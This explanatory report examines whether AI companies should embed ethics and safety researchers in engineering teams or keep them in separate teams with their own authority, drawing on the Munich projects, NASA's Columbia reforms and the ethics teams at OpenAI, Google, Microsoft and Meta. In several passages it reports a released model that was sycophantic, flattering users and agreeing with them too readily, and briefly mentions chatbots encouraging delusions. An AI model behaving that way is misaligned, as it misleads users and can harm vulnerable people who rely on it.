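# Ethics and safety researchers inside AI engineering teams: embedding, siloing and the evidence

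## What ethics and safety staff do in AI companies, and what siloing means

Besides engineers, companies that build large AI models employ people to judge how the models should behave and what harm they might do. Some are computer scientists. Others are humanities-trained researchers, a broad label for staff trained mainly in philosophy, history, law, anthropology or another humanistic or social field. They write guidance, design tests, review plans and argue in meetings, but much of that work changes a model only if an engineer acts on it. So it matters where in the company they work, and companies and scholars disagree about where that should be.

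Ethics and safety staff work in two overlapping fields. AI ethics developed around fairness, rights and harms already happening, such as a hiring tool that marks down women's applications. AI safety developed around making capable systems behave as their developers intend and avoiding severe harm, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Some problems, such as a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions, fall under both fields.

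Companies call much of this work "responsible AI". *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of the people who do it. In the earlier studies, individual advocates mostly improvised the work. Studies published since 2023 describe dedicated posts for responsible AI engineers, user researchers, ethics specialists and policy analysts. Their most common tasks include testing whether a system treats demographic groups differently, making its outputs explainable, and documenting how a team built it. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interview data and only two ran controlled experiments, so the review is better evidence of how staff experience their jobs than of how their work affects products.

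### How a company builds a model, and who decides

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes AI development as a series of overlapping stages. In the first, engineers and data workers collect text, images and other material from across the internet. They clean it with filters that remove duplicates, harmful content and some dangerous knowledge, so the people who write the filters decide what to exclude from the model's training data.

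Pre-training comes next. The model processes billions or trillions of examples and learns general patterns from them. A run takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The main decision is how to use the company's compute, its supply of computing power, and changing that decision halfway through is expensive. Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but does not yet behave consistently.

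In post-training, engineers shape how a model behaves by training it further on examples of good answers, or by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the others. Most of the choices that a philosopher or a clinician would recognise as ethical arise at this stage, and the large companies keep a written description of the behaviour they want. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its description the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone in the company can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and a group drawn from many departments approves the final wording. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a constitution, a written statement of how the model should act and why. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say in *Claude's Constitution* that its content directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

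Someone who can edit OpenAI's Model Spec but never sees the training results influences only how the company intends its models to behave. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from the document. Training can lag behind a new version of the text, or accidentally teach something inconsistent with it. Training also cannot cover every situation, and a model can learn to give the right answers for reasons that don't hold in other situations.

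Developers alternate between post-training and evaluation until the test results satisfy them, so whoever picks the tests has a large say in what counts as good enough. Engineers then combine the model with filters, web search and other parts to make a product, which the company releases and monitors.

Several AI companies have formal gatekeepers for releases that could pose the gravest risks. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level, and it documents its justification with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), a comparison on the forum LessWrong, lists the equivalent bodies at other companies that year: internal councils at Google DeepMind, and the board and a separate trust at Anthropic. Outsiders know much less about everyday decisions. The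 *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public and policymakers can learn little about how companies develop and test their most advanced models. Deng and colleagues report in their review that responsible-AI staff often have to work within timelines and budgets set by model developers or product teams.

### Four usual arrangements

A person in an embedded role works inside an engineering team and takes part in its daily decisions. Amanda Askell, one of several philosophers AI companies have hired, is an example. Axios (2026), in *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"*, describes her as a member of the technical staff in charge of shaping Claude's character. A separate team has its own management, budget and reporting line, and examines or advises on what other people build.

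A central group with contacts in each product team falls between these. The group writes policy for the whole company, and the contacts, often called champions, carry it to their colleagues. There is little research on how well this works. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers spent part of 2023 inside one technology organisation and sat in on three meetings of its governance team, eight meetings of project teams and four working sessions between a governance officer and a data scientist. They had come to improve the governance team's tools, but the more pressing problem was that practitioners on the projects felt little connection to the process and resisted it. The study covers a single organisation, though the researchers heard similar stories from colleagues elsewhere.

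Finally, a company may consult outside advisers, such as academics or doctors. Good ones are expensive and have little time. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which internal teams wanted domain experts to help evaluate a model but failed because of scheduling and money. Companies also combine these arrangements. Anthropic's constitution, for example, has staff authors and outside reviewers.

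### Four kinds of siloing

Ethics or safety staff are siloed when they are separated from the people, information, tools or decisions their work should affect. Someone can be separated from one of these without being separated from the others.

Organisational siloing means that ethics and safety staff are not included when colleagues make decisions. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 AI ethics practitioners for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* and found that they had to raise problems without any authority to make colleagues fix them. Reviews often began only when a product was ready to launch, so raising a problem looked like delaying the launch.

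Informational siloing means nobody tells the ethics staff what is going on. The people Ali and colleagues interviewed relied on personal contacts to find out, and they kept losing those contacts in frequent reorganisations.

Technical siloing is a lack of infrastructure access. The researcher knows what the team plans but cannot open the model, run tests or look at usage data. Companies sometimes have good reasons for restricting access. To prevent theft, OpenAI protects its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, with encryption, detailed logging and a rule that several people must approve access. These controls also keep out colleagues who haven't been approved.

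Intellectual siloing arises when groups read different literatures and use different words. Deng and colleagues report that staff with backgrounds in ethics, law or design often struggle to turn principles into instructions engineers can follow, and that engineers struggle to explain fairness audit results to non-engineers.

AI ethics and AI safety research are divided in the same way. Roytburg and Miller (2025) tried to measure this divide in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keyword lists and then a language model, and found 6,442 papers on either subject, by 20,690 authors. By keyword, 44.6% of these papers were purely about safety, 45.9% purely about ethics, and 9.5% mixed. They then linked co-authors in a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two such papers,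 and 83.1% of the links joined authors in the same field.

That figure probably overstates the split. Roytburg and Miller count 51% of the authors in the network as having a mixed record. They also report same-field shares of 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics, which are exactly consistent with that figure if the calculation includes only two groups. So they apparently left out the authors with mixed records or assigned each of them to one field.

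They also stress how few people connect the fields: 58.0% of the shortest paths between a safety author and an ethics author run through the best-connected 1% of authors. But that figure was still 52.9% when they shuffled the field labels at random, so most of this dependence is typical of co-author networks. The better evidence of a gap is that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs connect within five steps, compared with 21.5% with shuffled labels. This gap is moderate and applies to people who publish at conferences. People inside a company may read each other's work and talk to each other without ever writing a paper together.

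Roytburg and Miller trace the distance between the two sides to two complaints. Critics on the ethics side say that speculation about future catastrophe draws money and attention away from people AI is harming today. Critics on the engineering side say that a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" gives nobody anything to build. An ethicist who joins an engineering team is likely to hear the second complaint early.

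### An invented example: a user in distress

In an invented case, a man tells a company's chatbot that he has lost his job and sees no point in going on. He asks it to keep talking because he has nobody else. The chatbot could give him the number of a crisis line and then either end the conversation or stay. A psychologist on the company's separate ethics team thinks it should stay and steer him towards a person he trusts.

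At the data stage, engineers are deciding whether a filter for harmful content should remove forum threads about despair. A crude filter would also remove the threads in which strangers talk someone out of it. The psychologist would spot this problem at once, but she doesn't know the filter exists, and nobody has thought to ask her. During pre-training, she has no way to take part, and neither do most of the engineers.

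She has the most opportunity to contribute during post-training, when she can draft the paragraph of guidance, write example answers and score the chatbot's attempts. But she cannot decide how many of her examples go into the training mix, or how strongly the training also rewards answers that users enjoy, which may work against her guidance. If two engineers settle that trade-off between themselves, she finds out later or not at all.

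OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a five-step process in which the company defines the problem, measures it, checks the definitions with outside experts, retrains the model and adjusts the product, then measures again. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal responses, rated the model's answers or gave general advice, while OpenAI did the training. Clinicians who compared over 1,800 responses found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the retrained model than from an older model, GPT-4o. Outside advisers can evidently contribute a good deal at this stage. But the clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, so somebody at the company still had to decide the cases where they disagreed.

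When the invented company's model reaches evaluation, the psychologist can write difficult test conversations. She cannot make the engineers run them on every new version, or treat a failure as a reason to stop, unless someone with authority has made that a rule. An OpenAI release shows why such rules matter. In spring 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o that proved sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company's tests had looked good and trial users had seemed to like the model. Some expert testers had told the company that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, as OpenAI wrote in its account that May, but it had no release test for sycophancy and so no measurement to set against the good results. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the missing test as a sign that the update went out too early.

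The psychologist can write to whoever approves the release, but a formal risk process may not help her. OpenAI's framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over a model, and its benchmark for severe harm is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. One man's conversation falls outside the framework, so ordinary product tests have to catch it. OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models in October 2025.

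After release, people with access to usage data know things that the psychologist does not. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Nobody without that access could produce this estimate or find out whether a new wording had helped. Advisers can still influence substantial decisions about later versions if the company asks them. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI says that clinicians informed its decisions on when the system should keep a note of earlier warning signs and how long the note should count.

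### Where the call to embed came from

The idea of moving ethics and safety staff into technical teams came from publicly funded science. The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read the whole of human DNA, paid for a programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), whose scholars worked in parallel with the geneticists. Smolka and Fisher (2024) write in *Technology assessment in science and engineering* that the programme came to be seen as powerless over the science because the two ran in parallel.

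When the US Congress moved to fund nanotechnology, legislators feared another public backlash. The 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003 therefore called for "integrating research on societal, ethical, and environmental concerns with nanotechnology research and development". According to *Mapping the Integrative Field* (Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2015), the law brought societal research into laboratories and training programmes and authorised money for two large research centres. It also prompted Erik Fisher to develop socio-technical integration research (STIR), a method for placing humanists in laboratories. Fisher co-wrote both these histories, so the verdict on ELSI comes from someone with a stake in the alternative, and he and Smolka report ELSI's reputation without measuring its effects. The legislators also wanted the public to accept nanotechnology,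 which is a different aim from giving critics power over it.

The argument for integration rests on a dilemma that Smolka and Fisher take from a 1980 book by David Collingridge. People can still change a technology's course early on, before they can foresee its effects, but can hardly change it by the time those effects are visible. Embedding targets the period in between, while engineers are still making routine choices. With the chatbot, nobody can tell at the data stage how it will answer the man, and by launch, when everyone can tell, nobody wants to revisit the question.

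### Four views on where these staff should sit

Advocates of embedding want ethics and safety researchers inside engineering teams because those teams make the small, frequent choices that together shape a model's behaviour.

Defenders of a separate team answer that ethics and safety staff cannot stop a product if they report to its managers, and that they need their own management, budget and authority.

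Others would give the work no special home and make it part of every engineer's job.

And some hold that placement matters less than power, and would put these staff wherever they can change or block a decision.

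## The case for placing specialists inside engineering teams

Advocates of embedding argue that an ethicist who is absent while engineers design a system gets involved too late, sees too little of the work and asks for the wrong changes. The fullest statement of this view comes from medical AI. In *Embedded ethics*, McLennan, Fiske and colleagues (2022) call for ethicists "in the heart of development teams", working through problems with the engineers from planning to release. They think having an ethicist on call isn't enough, because engineers may not notice the problems they need help with.

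Executives at AI companies have begun to make the same argument. According to The Next Web, when OpenAI merged its safety group into its research division in 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said safety staff would now take part in decisions about a model from the start instead of checking it just before launch.

The view combines three arguments, about timing, detail and knowledge, and they are not equally strong.

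### Timing

The timing argument starts from Collingridge's dilemma, that a technology is easiest to change before anyone can foresee its effects. *Embedded Ethics in Practice* (Willem, Fritzsche and colleagues, 2024) applies this to an ethicist's work. Nobody can address a problem before identifying it, and a problem found after release may already have hurt someone. So an ethicist is most useful when there is a data set or prototype to examine but engineers haven't yet built much on it.

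This argument alone supports only earlier reviews. The case for embedding also requires that the useful time for review differ for each part of the system. A team may decide what data to collect in March, settle the interface in June and choose what to log in September. An outsider can't know in advance which meetings will matter, but a specialist who attends all of them will be there when these decisions are made.

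McLennan and colleagues point out that medical ethics committees often first see an AI application when it reaches clinical trials, after the developers have finished much of it. A committee can still object, but by then changing the training set would mean starting again.

The argument applies less clearly to language models. Repeating pre-training is expensive, so a bad filter on the training data may affect a model for as long as the company uses it. Post-training is easier to redo. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after its launch in May 2024, and it began withdrawing the sycophantic update of April 2025 within days. An ethicist who misses one round of post-training can work on the next. But frequent updates also make outside review harder, because a committee that needed three months for each verdict would often still be reviewing one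 version when the company replaced it. The case for having an ethicist on the post-training team therefore depends more on the speed of updates than on whether decisions can be reversed.

### Small choices

Advocates of embedding say that values enter a system mainly through many small choices, such as which fields a form has, which patients a data set includes and which errors the training penalises most. Outsiders can read a company's published principles but rarely see the choices that put them into effect. In *Embedding ethics into every step of emerging technologies*, written for the Bavarian Institute for Digital Transformation, researchers at the Technical University of Munich warn that many important issues "may well go unnoticed by ethicists hired only for brief consultations". One of their examples is an extra component that raises a robot's price until few of the people it could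 help can afford it. The engineer choosing parts may see adding it as a purely technical decision.

Willem and colleagues describe two cases from their own projects. In one, two software engineers, an ethicist and a doctor developed an algorithm to advise on moral dilemmas in hospitals, such as whether to go ahead with a treatment. If the algorithm had asked only how much longer the patient would live, a doctor who thought the patient's quality of life was decisive would have had nowhere to enter it. The team therefore looked for every factor that might matter, reasoning that deleting an unnecessary field later would do less harm than leaving out a relevant one.

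In the other case, researchers tested models that flag abnormalities in chest X-rays. The gap in performance between men and women was wider among old patients than young ones, which left old women at a particular disadvantage. Checking sex and age separately would have understated the problem.

The X-ray test doesn't strictly require embedding, since an outside auditor with the model and the patient data could run it. The missing field is a stronger example for embedding, because the best time to add it is before anyone outside the team has seen the form.

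Each OpenAI model update combines many small adjustments. After one update made a model sycophantic, the company's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may together have caused the problem. The engineers who made those adjustments worked on them directly, yet the company still released the update. Being close to the work helps only if the person there knows what to look for and colleagues act on the warning.

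### What can be changed cheaply

An outside critic may know what she wants changed without knowing how much work it would take. The psychologist in the invented chatbot case might demand that the engineers filter the pre-training data again, which would mean a new training run. An engineer at the next desk might tell her that adding a few hundred example conversations in post-training would have much the same effect within a week. If she worked on a separate team, she might never hear of that option, and the engineer might not find out that anyone wanted the change.

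The best-documented real example is a robot project in Munich. In *Putting Embedded Ethics and Social Science into practice*, Breuer, Witz and colleagues (2024) describe their work with the engineers of GARMI, a humanoid robot for the care of older people. The project's ethicists had begun with the philosophical concept of responsibility. Its lawyers raised the more immediate point that if the robot injures someone, investigators need stored data to reconstruct what happened. The engineers then proposed a data recorder. Meanwhile, the social scientists led focus groups with care workers and members of the public, from which the team concluded that technical experts shouldn't be the only people able to understand the recordings. So the team designed a recorder that stores as little data as possible and displays an incident visually, so that nurses and older users can understand it, not only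 programmers.

This account comes from the team itself, including its robotics researchers, and there was no comparison project without ethicists. A lawyer consulted for an afternoon might also have suggested a recorder, since aircraft have carried them for decades. She would have been less likely to come up with the display for nurses, which took months of joint work with people who knew the robot and people who knew the wards.

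Knowing which changes are easy to make can also narrow what an ethicist proposes. Adding the recorder did not change the robot's purpose. An ethicist who has learned to ask for easy changes may stop asking whether older people would be better off with more nurses. McLennan and colleagues want ethicists to work without assuming that technology is the best solution to a social need, which is harder for someone helping to build the technology.

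### The embedded ethics proposal and the Munich projects

The Munich group first set out its proposal in a short article, *An embedded ethics approach for AI development* (McLennan, Fiske and colleagues, 2020), which called for considering social, ethical and legal issues throughout development "in a deeply integrated, collaborative and interdisciplinary way". The more detailed 2022 paper describes a "gold standard" in which one or more ethicists are dedicated members of the development team. It cites the precedent of Jeantine Lunshof, an ethicist who has spent years at Harvard's Wyss Institute, where she attends laboratory meetings, helps draft research protocols and co-writes papers. A team that can't afford this can have an ethicist from elsewhere join its regular meetings. In either case, the paper recommends agreeing at the outset how often to meet, who decides and how to handle disagreements.

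An embedded ethicist identifies an issue, relates it to existing writing on similar issues, and offers the team a choice of defensible responses. She also has to state which ethical theory she is relying on and why it suits the project. McLennan and colleagues suggest one arrangement, borrowed from ethics advice in hospitals, in which the lead developer makes the final decision, though they also allow for sharing it more widely. They do not try to govern the technology, because they believe that doing so would prevent open discussion with engineers.

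TUM began trying this in 2019. By 2024 its embedded ethicists and social scientists had worked in seven health projects, on subjects including skin disease, genetic risk scores, brain implants and care robots. According to Willem and colleagues, these researchers attend team meetings, work in the same building where possible, interview and observe the team, check data for bias, run workshops and write papers with the engineers. Willem and colleagues recommend at least one full-time post for the whole project, and advise teams with less money to embed a researcher only for particular phases. They also advise agreeing early on what the job includes, because engineers often hope that the embedded researcher will do an ethics board's job of judging whether their studies are acceptable.

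Responsible Robotics, the project behind the data recorder, had far more people than most projects could expect. McLennan and colleagues expect that most would have a single ethicist. Four university groups, in science and technology policy, medical ethics, robotics and law, each supplied one or two researchers for the daily work. They joined an engineering team of 19 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers under six senior ones. Two of the project's roboticists came from the engineering team but were paid from the ethics grant, and they acted as go-betweens. The group met weekly, held larger meetings every quarter and sat in on the engineers' planning sessions.

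According to Breuer and colleagues, the collaboration lasted more than four years, from 2020 to 2024. The funder's project page, bidt's *Responsible Robotics*, lists June 2023 as the end date, but the joint work on GARMI continued after the grant ended. In a TUM interview, *Professor Alena Buyx on the embedded ethics approach in AI development*, Buyx, one of the project's leaders, described ethicists joining a development team "from day one". The Responsible Robotics team joined two years after the engineers had started and missed the formative stage. But the engineers were still working on their first prototype, and Breuer and colleagues think this helped because the team had something concrete to discuss and could still influence the design, which is consistent with the timing argument.

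Responsible Robotics got its money from bidt, which divided it equally among the university chairs involved, so the ethicists did not depend on the engineers or on one another for funding. McLennan and colleagues leave open who would pay in a company. They suggest public money for pilot projects in universities, and think companies could take over once embedded ethics has been shown to benefit "the bottom line". A company that funds ethicists for that reason may not keep one for long if her advice costs it money.

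### Philosophers at AI companies

AI companies employ their own philosophers, and in 2026 the hiring became news. The University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, recommended philosophy to young people and said of philosophers, "We've just hired a whole bunch of them here." In July the *New York Times* ran a feature on the trend. Daily Nous' *NYT: "The Revenge of the Philosophy Major"* (2026), from a news site for philosophers, lists Amanda Askell, Iason Gabriel, Geoff Keeling, Robert Long and Patrick Butlin among the people featured. Only three of these five work for companies that build large models, since Long and Butlin work at Eleos AI, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could have wellbeing.

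Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) lists Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, with Harvey Lederman joining in July. For Google DeepMind, it lists Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas, "and probably others". The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* adds Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind, bringing the number named at the two companies to eleven. The Week also repeats a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company employed "hundreds of moral philosophers" when it designed ChatGPT's rules. A group that large presumably consisted mostly of outside advisers.

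Some of Anthropic's philosophers work very close to training. Claude's constitution lists Askell, who leads the work on Claude's character, and Carlsmith as its first two authors, and Lederman said he was joining "to work on alignment and character". In the Munich model, an ethicist advises engineers, who then decide what to build. Anthropic's approach goes further because the philosophers' text is itself training material, so their wording can affect the model without an engineer first translating it into a technical requirement. Experiments are needed to establish how far such a document changes a model's behaviour.

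The philosophers' work at Google DeepMind includes designing tests of moral competence, which assess whether a model's moral judgements are acceptable and whether it reaches them for good reasons. A test influences a model less directly than a constitution does, because someone has to decide to run it and then act on the result. Keeling, at Google, studies AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems have interests that people ought to respect. This research need not involve a model in training.

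Counting philosophers is therefore not a reliable way to count embedded roles. Readers of Daily Nous added a lawyer at Anthropic and a policy specialist at Meta, who both have philosophical training but whose jobs don't obviously involve model development. Another reader, Samuel Elgin, described consulting for AI firms, where he gives a model a moral dilemma, presses it on the weak points in its argument and writes up how well it reasoned. "The actual programming of the AI is completely beyond me", he wrote. The company gets a philosopher's judgement of its model, but Elgin gets little chance to learn what the engineers could change, which is the gap the knowledge argument identifies.

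Most philosophers may not qualify for the jobs closest to model training. In the same discussion, a doctoral student in AI ethics wrote that most openings at AI firms required hands-on programming. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist*, for the team that shapes ChatGPT's personality, calls for strong machine-learning engineering skills. If that is typical, companies may embed many people who work on a model's behaviour but few who studied mainly the humanities.

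### OpenAI's Model Behavior team

OpenAI's Model Behavior team is the clearest recent case of a company moving specialists into an engineering group. The team, about 14 researchers, shaped the personality of OpenAI's models and worked on reducing sycophancy. TechCrunch first reported the move in September 2025, in *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*, which Ammon News republished. In an August memo, Chen told staff that the team would join the larger Post Training team and report to its head, Max Schwarzer. He said it was time to bring the team's work closer to core model development. OpenAI confirmed the change. Joanne Jang, the Model Behavior team's founder and leader, left to start OAI Labs, a group meant to invent new ways for people to work with AI.

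The detail argument supports the move because a model's manner depends heavily on what engineers reward in post-training. The memo came about four months after the sycophancy failure, though it is unclear whether the failure led to it. The team moved closer to the decisions but lost its founder and its separate reporting line. Because the team had always built things, we can learn little from the move about what happens when a company embeds people whose job is to object.

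OpenAI still had a team of model behavior specialists after the merger. By 2026 a Personality & Model Behavior team was working within a group called Personal AGI, and OpenAI listed its vacancies under post-training. The job advertisement describes an interest in how individual users want ChatGPT to behave, and in models that feel "uniquely tailored to each user". Sycophancy partly consists of giving users what they want, so a team with this aim needs somebody willing to say when the tailoring has gone too far.

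### Losing distance

The standard objection to embedding is that an ethicist who shares a team's deadlines, lunches and employer may come to see its problems as the team does. She may learn which objections irritate people and raise fewer of them without anyone telling her to. Critics of OpenAI's 2026 merger made the same point about reporting lines, telling The Next Web that a safety team inside research has less structural independence. Critics of the philosopher hires add that a company gains respectability from employing philosophers, whatever the philosophers do there.

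The Munich researchers' own account contains some evidence for the objection. Breuer and colleagues designed their main study with the engineers and kept to the engineers' framing of the problem, which was how to involve users. They also describe part of their role as serving the host project's goals.

Earlier, though, the embedded social scientists had criticised those engineers' sessions for care workers, at which the engineers showed videos of the robot, assured people that there was nothing to fear and taught them to operate a robot arm. The social scientists objected that the sessions were designed to win acceptance and taught the engineers little about nursing. They then organised a workshop at which three roboticists and three nursing experts built Lego models together and discussed what care robots should be for. An outside reviewer would probably never have attended the original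 sessions. The best reply that advocates of embedding have is that the distance that keeps critics independent also prevents them from seeing much of what deserves criticism.

McLennan and colleagues also reply that a company can protect an embedded ethicist. They accept that she may face "extreme power differentials" and that commercial interests may override her advice. They want teams to have an agreed procedure for disagreements and to report publicly, as far as confidentiality allows, which ethical issues came up, how they reasoned about them and what they left unresolved. They also expect that outside enforcement, such as regulation or certification, will sometimes be necessary.

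This concedes a lot, because it means an ethicist inside the team sometimes needs someone outside it who can compel the company to act. The Munich researchers' main protection was funding that the engineers didn't control, which a philosopher on an AI company's payroll doesn't have.

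## The case for a separate team with its own authority, and how such teams have fared

Defenders of a separate team argue that an embedded specialist depends on the people she may need to stop. Suppose the product manager of the invented chatbot also sets the psychologist's pay. If the psychologist holds up a release, the manager sees a missed date and an irritated team that week. If she was right, some conversations months later don't go wrong, but nobody can point to a harm that didn't happen. Even a fair-minded manager will therefore tend to undervalue her work, and she will probably notice.

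An embedded researcher's need for goodwill can discourage her from objecting, much as her pay can, because she relies on engineers to invite her to meetings, explain the code and run her tests. If she therefore saves her objections for the worst problems, the team never hears about the others. This can happen even when nobody is greedy or dishonest, so hiring nicer managers would not solve the problem.

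On this view, a safety and ethics team needs its own budget, so that a product manager can't cut the staff who check the product. It should report to someone whose targets don't include the launch date, which in practice means the chief executive or the board. It also needs the right to delay a release until it withdraws its objection or a senior executive overrules it and signs the decision. A company can grant any one of these without the others. But it can ignore the reports of a well-funded team that has no right to delay a release, and a team with that right but only four staff will rarely finish its tests in time to use it.

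A separate team also has drawbacks. If people blame reviewers for accidents but not for delays, the reviewers have a reason to say no too often. The team's independence is also limited, because everyone in the company works for the same chief executive. The team still depends on people who want the product to launch, although they are more senior and have more to lose from a disaster.

### The Columbia recommendation

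The best-known official endorsement of this argument followed the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. Engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers refused. On 1 February the shuttle broke up as it re-entered the atmosphere, killing all seven astronauts.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board treated both the foam and NASA's organisation as causes of the accident. The commission on the 1986 loss of the shuttle Challenger had already criticised a "silent safety" system, in which budget cuts had left safety staff short of people, independence and authority. Seventeen years later, the Board expected NASA to have built a vigorous safety organisation, but found overconfident managers who relied on layers of regulations, and the remains of a once-strong safety programme.

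Part of the explanation was that the shuttle programme paid for much of the safety work meant to check it. The programme could also waive its own technical requirements. Those requirements did not allow debris to damage the shuttle, but after foam had hit it on earlier flights without disaster, managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance matter. "The programme should not be deciding its own margins," said Stephen Turcotte, a member of the Board, quoted in Warwick's report for FlightGlobal.

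The Board therefore recommended an independent technical authority, whose duties are listed in Spaceflight Now. The authority would maintain the technical standards and have sole power to waive them. It would run the hazard reporting systems, decide what counted as an anomalous event, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

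Two of these powers would matter a good deal in an AI company. The first is granting waivers. Under the Board's scheme, the person who decides whether to launch a model that has failed a release test could not work for the product team. The second is deciding what counts as an anomaly. When testers expressed unease about OpenAI's sycophantic update, such an authority could have declared it an anomaly and required an investigation before launch.

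The comparison is weaker on standards. Engineers can state how much heat or strain a wing must survive, but nobody can yet state as exactly how a chatbot should answer someone in despair, and even clinicians disagree. A body that controls waivers needs written standards to enforce, and an AI company would first have to write many of them.

NASA's experience after the Columbia accident also shows how much independent safety officials can achieve without having the final say. By 2004 NASA had set up an Engineering and Safety Center to carry out independent tests and reviews across the agency. In June 2006 its chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery, because they still had doubts about foam. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery flew safely that July. Unlike the engineers' request for pictures of Columbia's wing,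 the officials' objection reached the top of the agency and went on record, and Griffin had to take responsibility for rejecting it.

### Three lines of defence

Banking offers a model with three lines of defence. The traders and lenders who take risks are the first line, because they are supposed to control those risks. Risk managers and compliance officers are the second. They set limits, monitor whether the traders keep to them, and challenge decisions. Internal auditors are the third. They check whether the other two lines are doing their jobs, and they report to the board so that the executives they examine can't suppress their findings.

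Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, proposes that AI companies adopt the same structure. Researchers, engineers and product managers would be the first line and keep the main responsibility for the risks of what they build. A risk team, together with legal, compliance and ethics staff, would be the second line, and an internal audit team would be the third. Schuett expects the structure to expose risks that nobody is covering, make risk management more effective, and help the board supervise executives.

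The model allows for both embedded and separate staff. An ethicist who helps engineers choose training examples works in the first line, and a colleague who decides whether the resulting model meets the company's standard works in the second. A company runs into difficulty when it asks one person to do both. If the psychologist wrote the guidance for conversations about suicide and chose the examples, she is the wrong person to certify that the chatbot now handles them well, even if she is honest.

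Many banks had three lines on paper before the 2008 financial crisis, which should temper enthusiasm for the model. *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) lists common weaknesses: the first line had incentives to take risks, the second lacked independence and expertise, and internal auditors assessed risks inadequately. It proposes adding external auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line. Advocates of embedding would expect the second line to lack expertise, and a risk officer who doesn't understand a trade can't challenge the trader. An AI company's second line would face the same problem if its staff couldn't inspect the model or follow the training code.

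### Google's Ethical AI team

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell co-led Google's Ethical AI team, roughly a dozen researchers who studied bias and other social harms of machine learning. The team was part of the company's research division, so it did not answer to the managers of particular products.

In late 2020 Gebru and several co-authors, including Mitchell, wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. Google managers asked her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google employees. She set conditions for staying and said she would agree on a leaving date if they were not met. On 2 December Google told her it accepted her resignation with immediate effect, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that the paper had ignored too much relevant work and did not meet the company's standard for publication. Thousands of Google employees and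 outside supporters signed a letter of protest.

Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. She had used automated scripts to search her work email for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems.

Google kept the team. In the same month it put Marian Croak, a senior engineer, in charge of a new centre for responsible AI that included Ethical AI, and Croak said in May that the company planned to double its research staff in the field to 200. But the team had lost both its leaders within three months, after a dispute over whether it could publish criticism of a technology that Google was building. Although the team was separate from the product teams, it still needed executives to approve its papers. It also had no formal say over releases,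 so the episode offers little evidence of how a team with that power would have fared.

### Microsoft's Ethics and Society team

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team had about 30 members at its peak in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. Another group, the Office of Responsible AI, wrote the company's rules. When product teams couldn't tell what the rules required of them, Ethics and Society helped them work out designs that complied.

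According to a March 2023 report in the newsletter Platformer, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganisation in October 2022 and moved most of the others elsewhere in the company. John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, told the staff that the work would continue, with more of it done within product teams. He also said that senior executives were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly. Microsoft closed what remained of the team in March 2023, during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people.

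Microsoft replied that it had been adding responsible-AI staff in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. That May its president, Brad Smith, wrote that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, just over a third of them full-time. By those figures, the company still had more than 100 full-time specialists after closing a team of seven, so the closure doesn't show that it gave up the work. But it did lose a group whose whole job was to translate between the rule-writers and the engineers, while it kept the group with formal authority.

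### Meta's Responsible AI team

Facebook (now Meta) built up its Responsible AI team after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on tens of millions of users. According to *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (波波夫, 2026), a commentary for Tencent's research institute, the company sought scholars who had academic standing and could turn ethics into working checks. The team studied questions such as whether Meta's systems treated different groups of users fairly. Meta did not publish the team's size.

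In November 2023 Meta split the team up. Most members moved to the group building its generative AI products, and others to the group running its AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI and that the staff would continue to support that work across the company.

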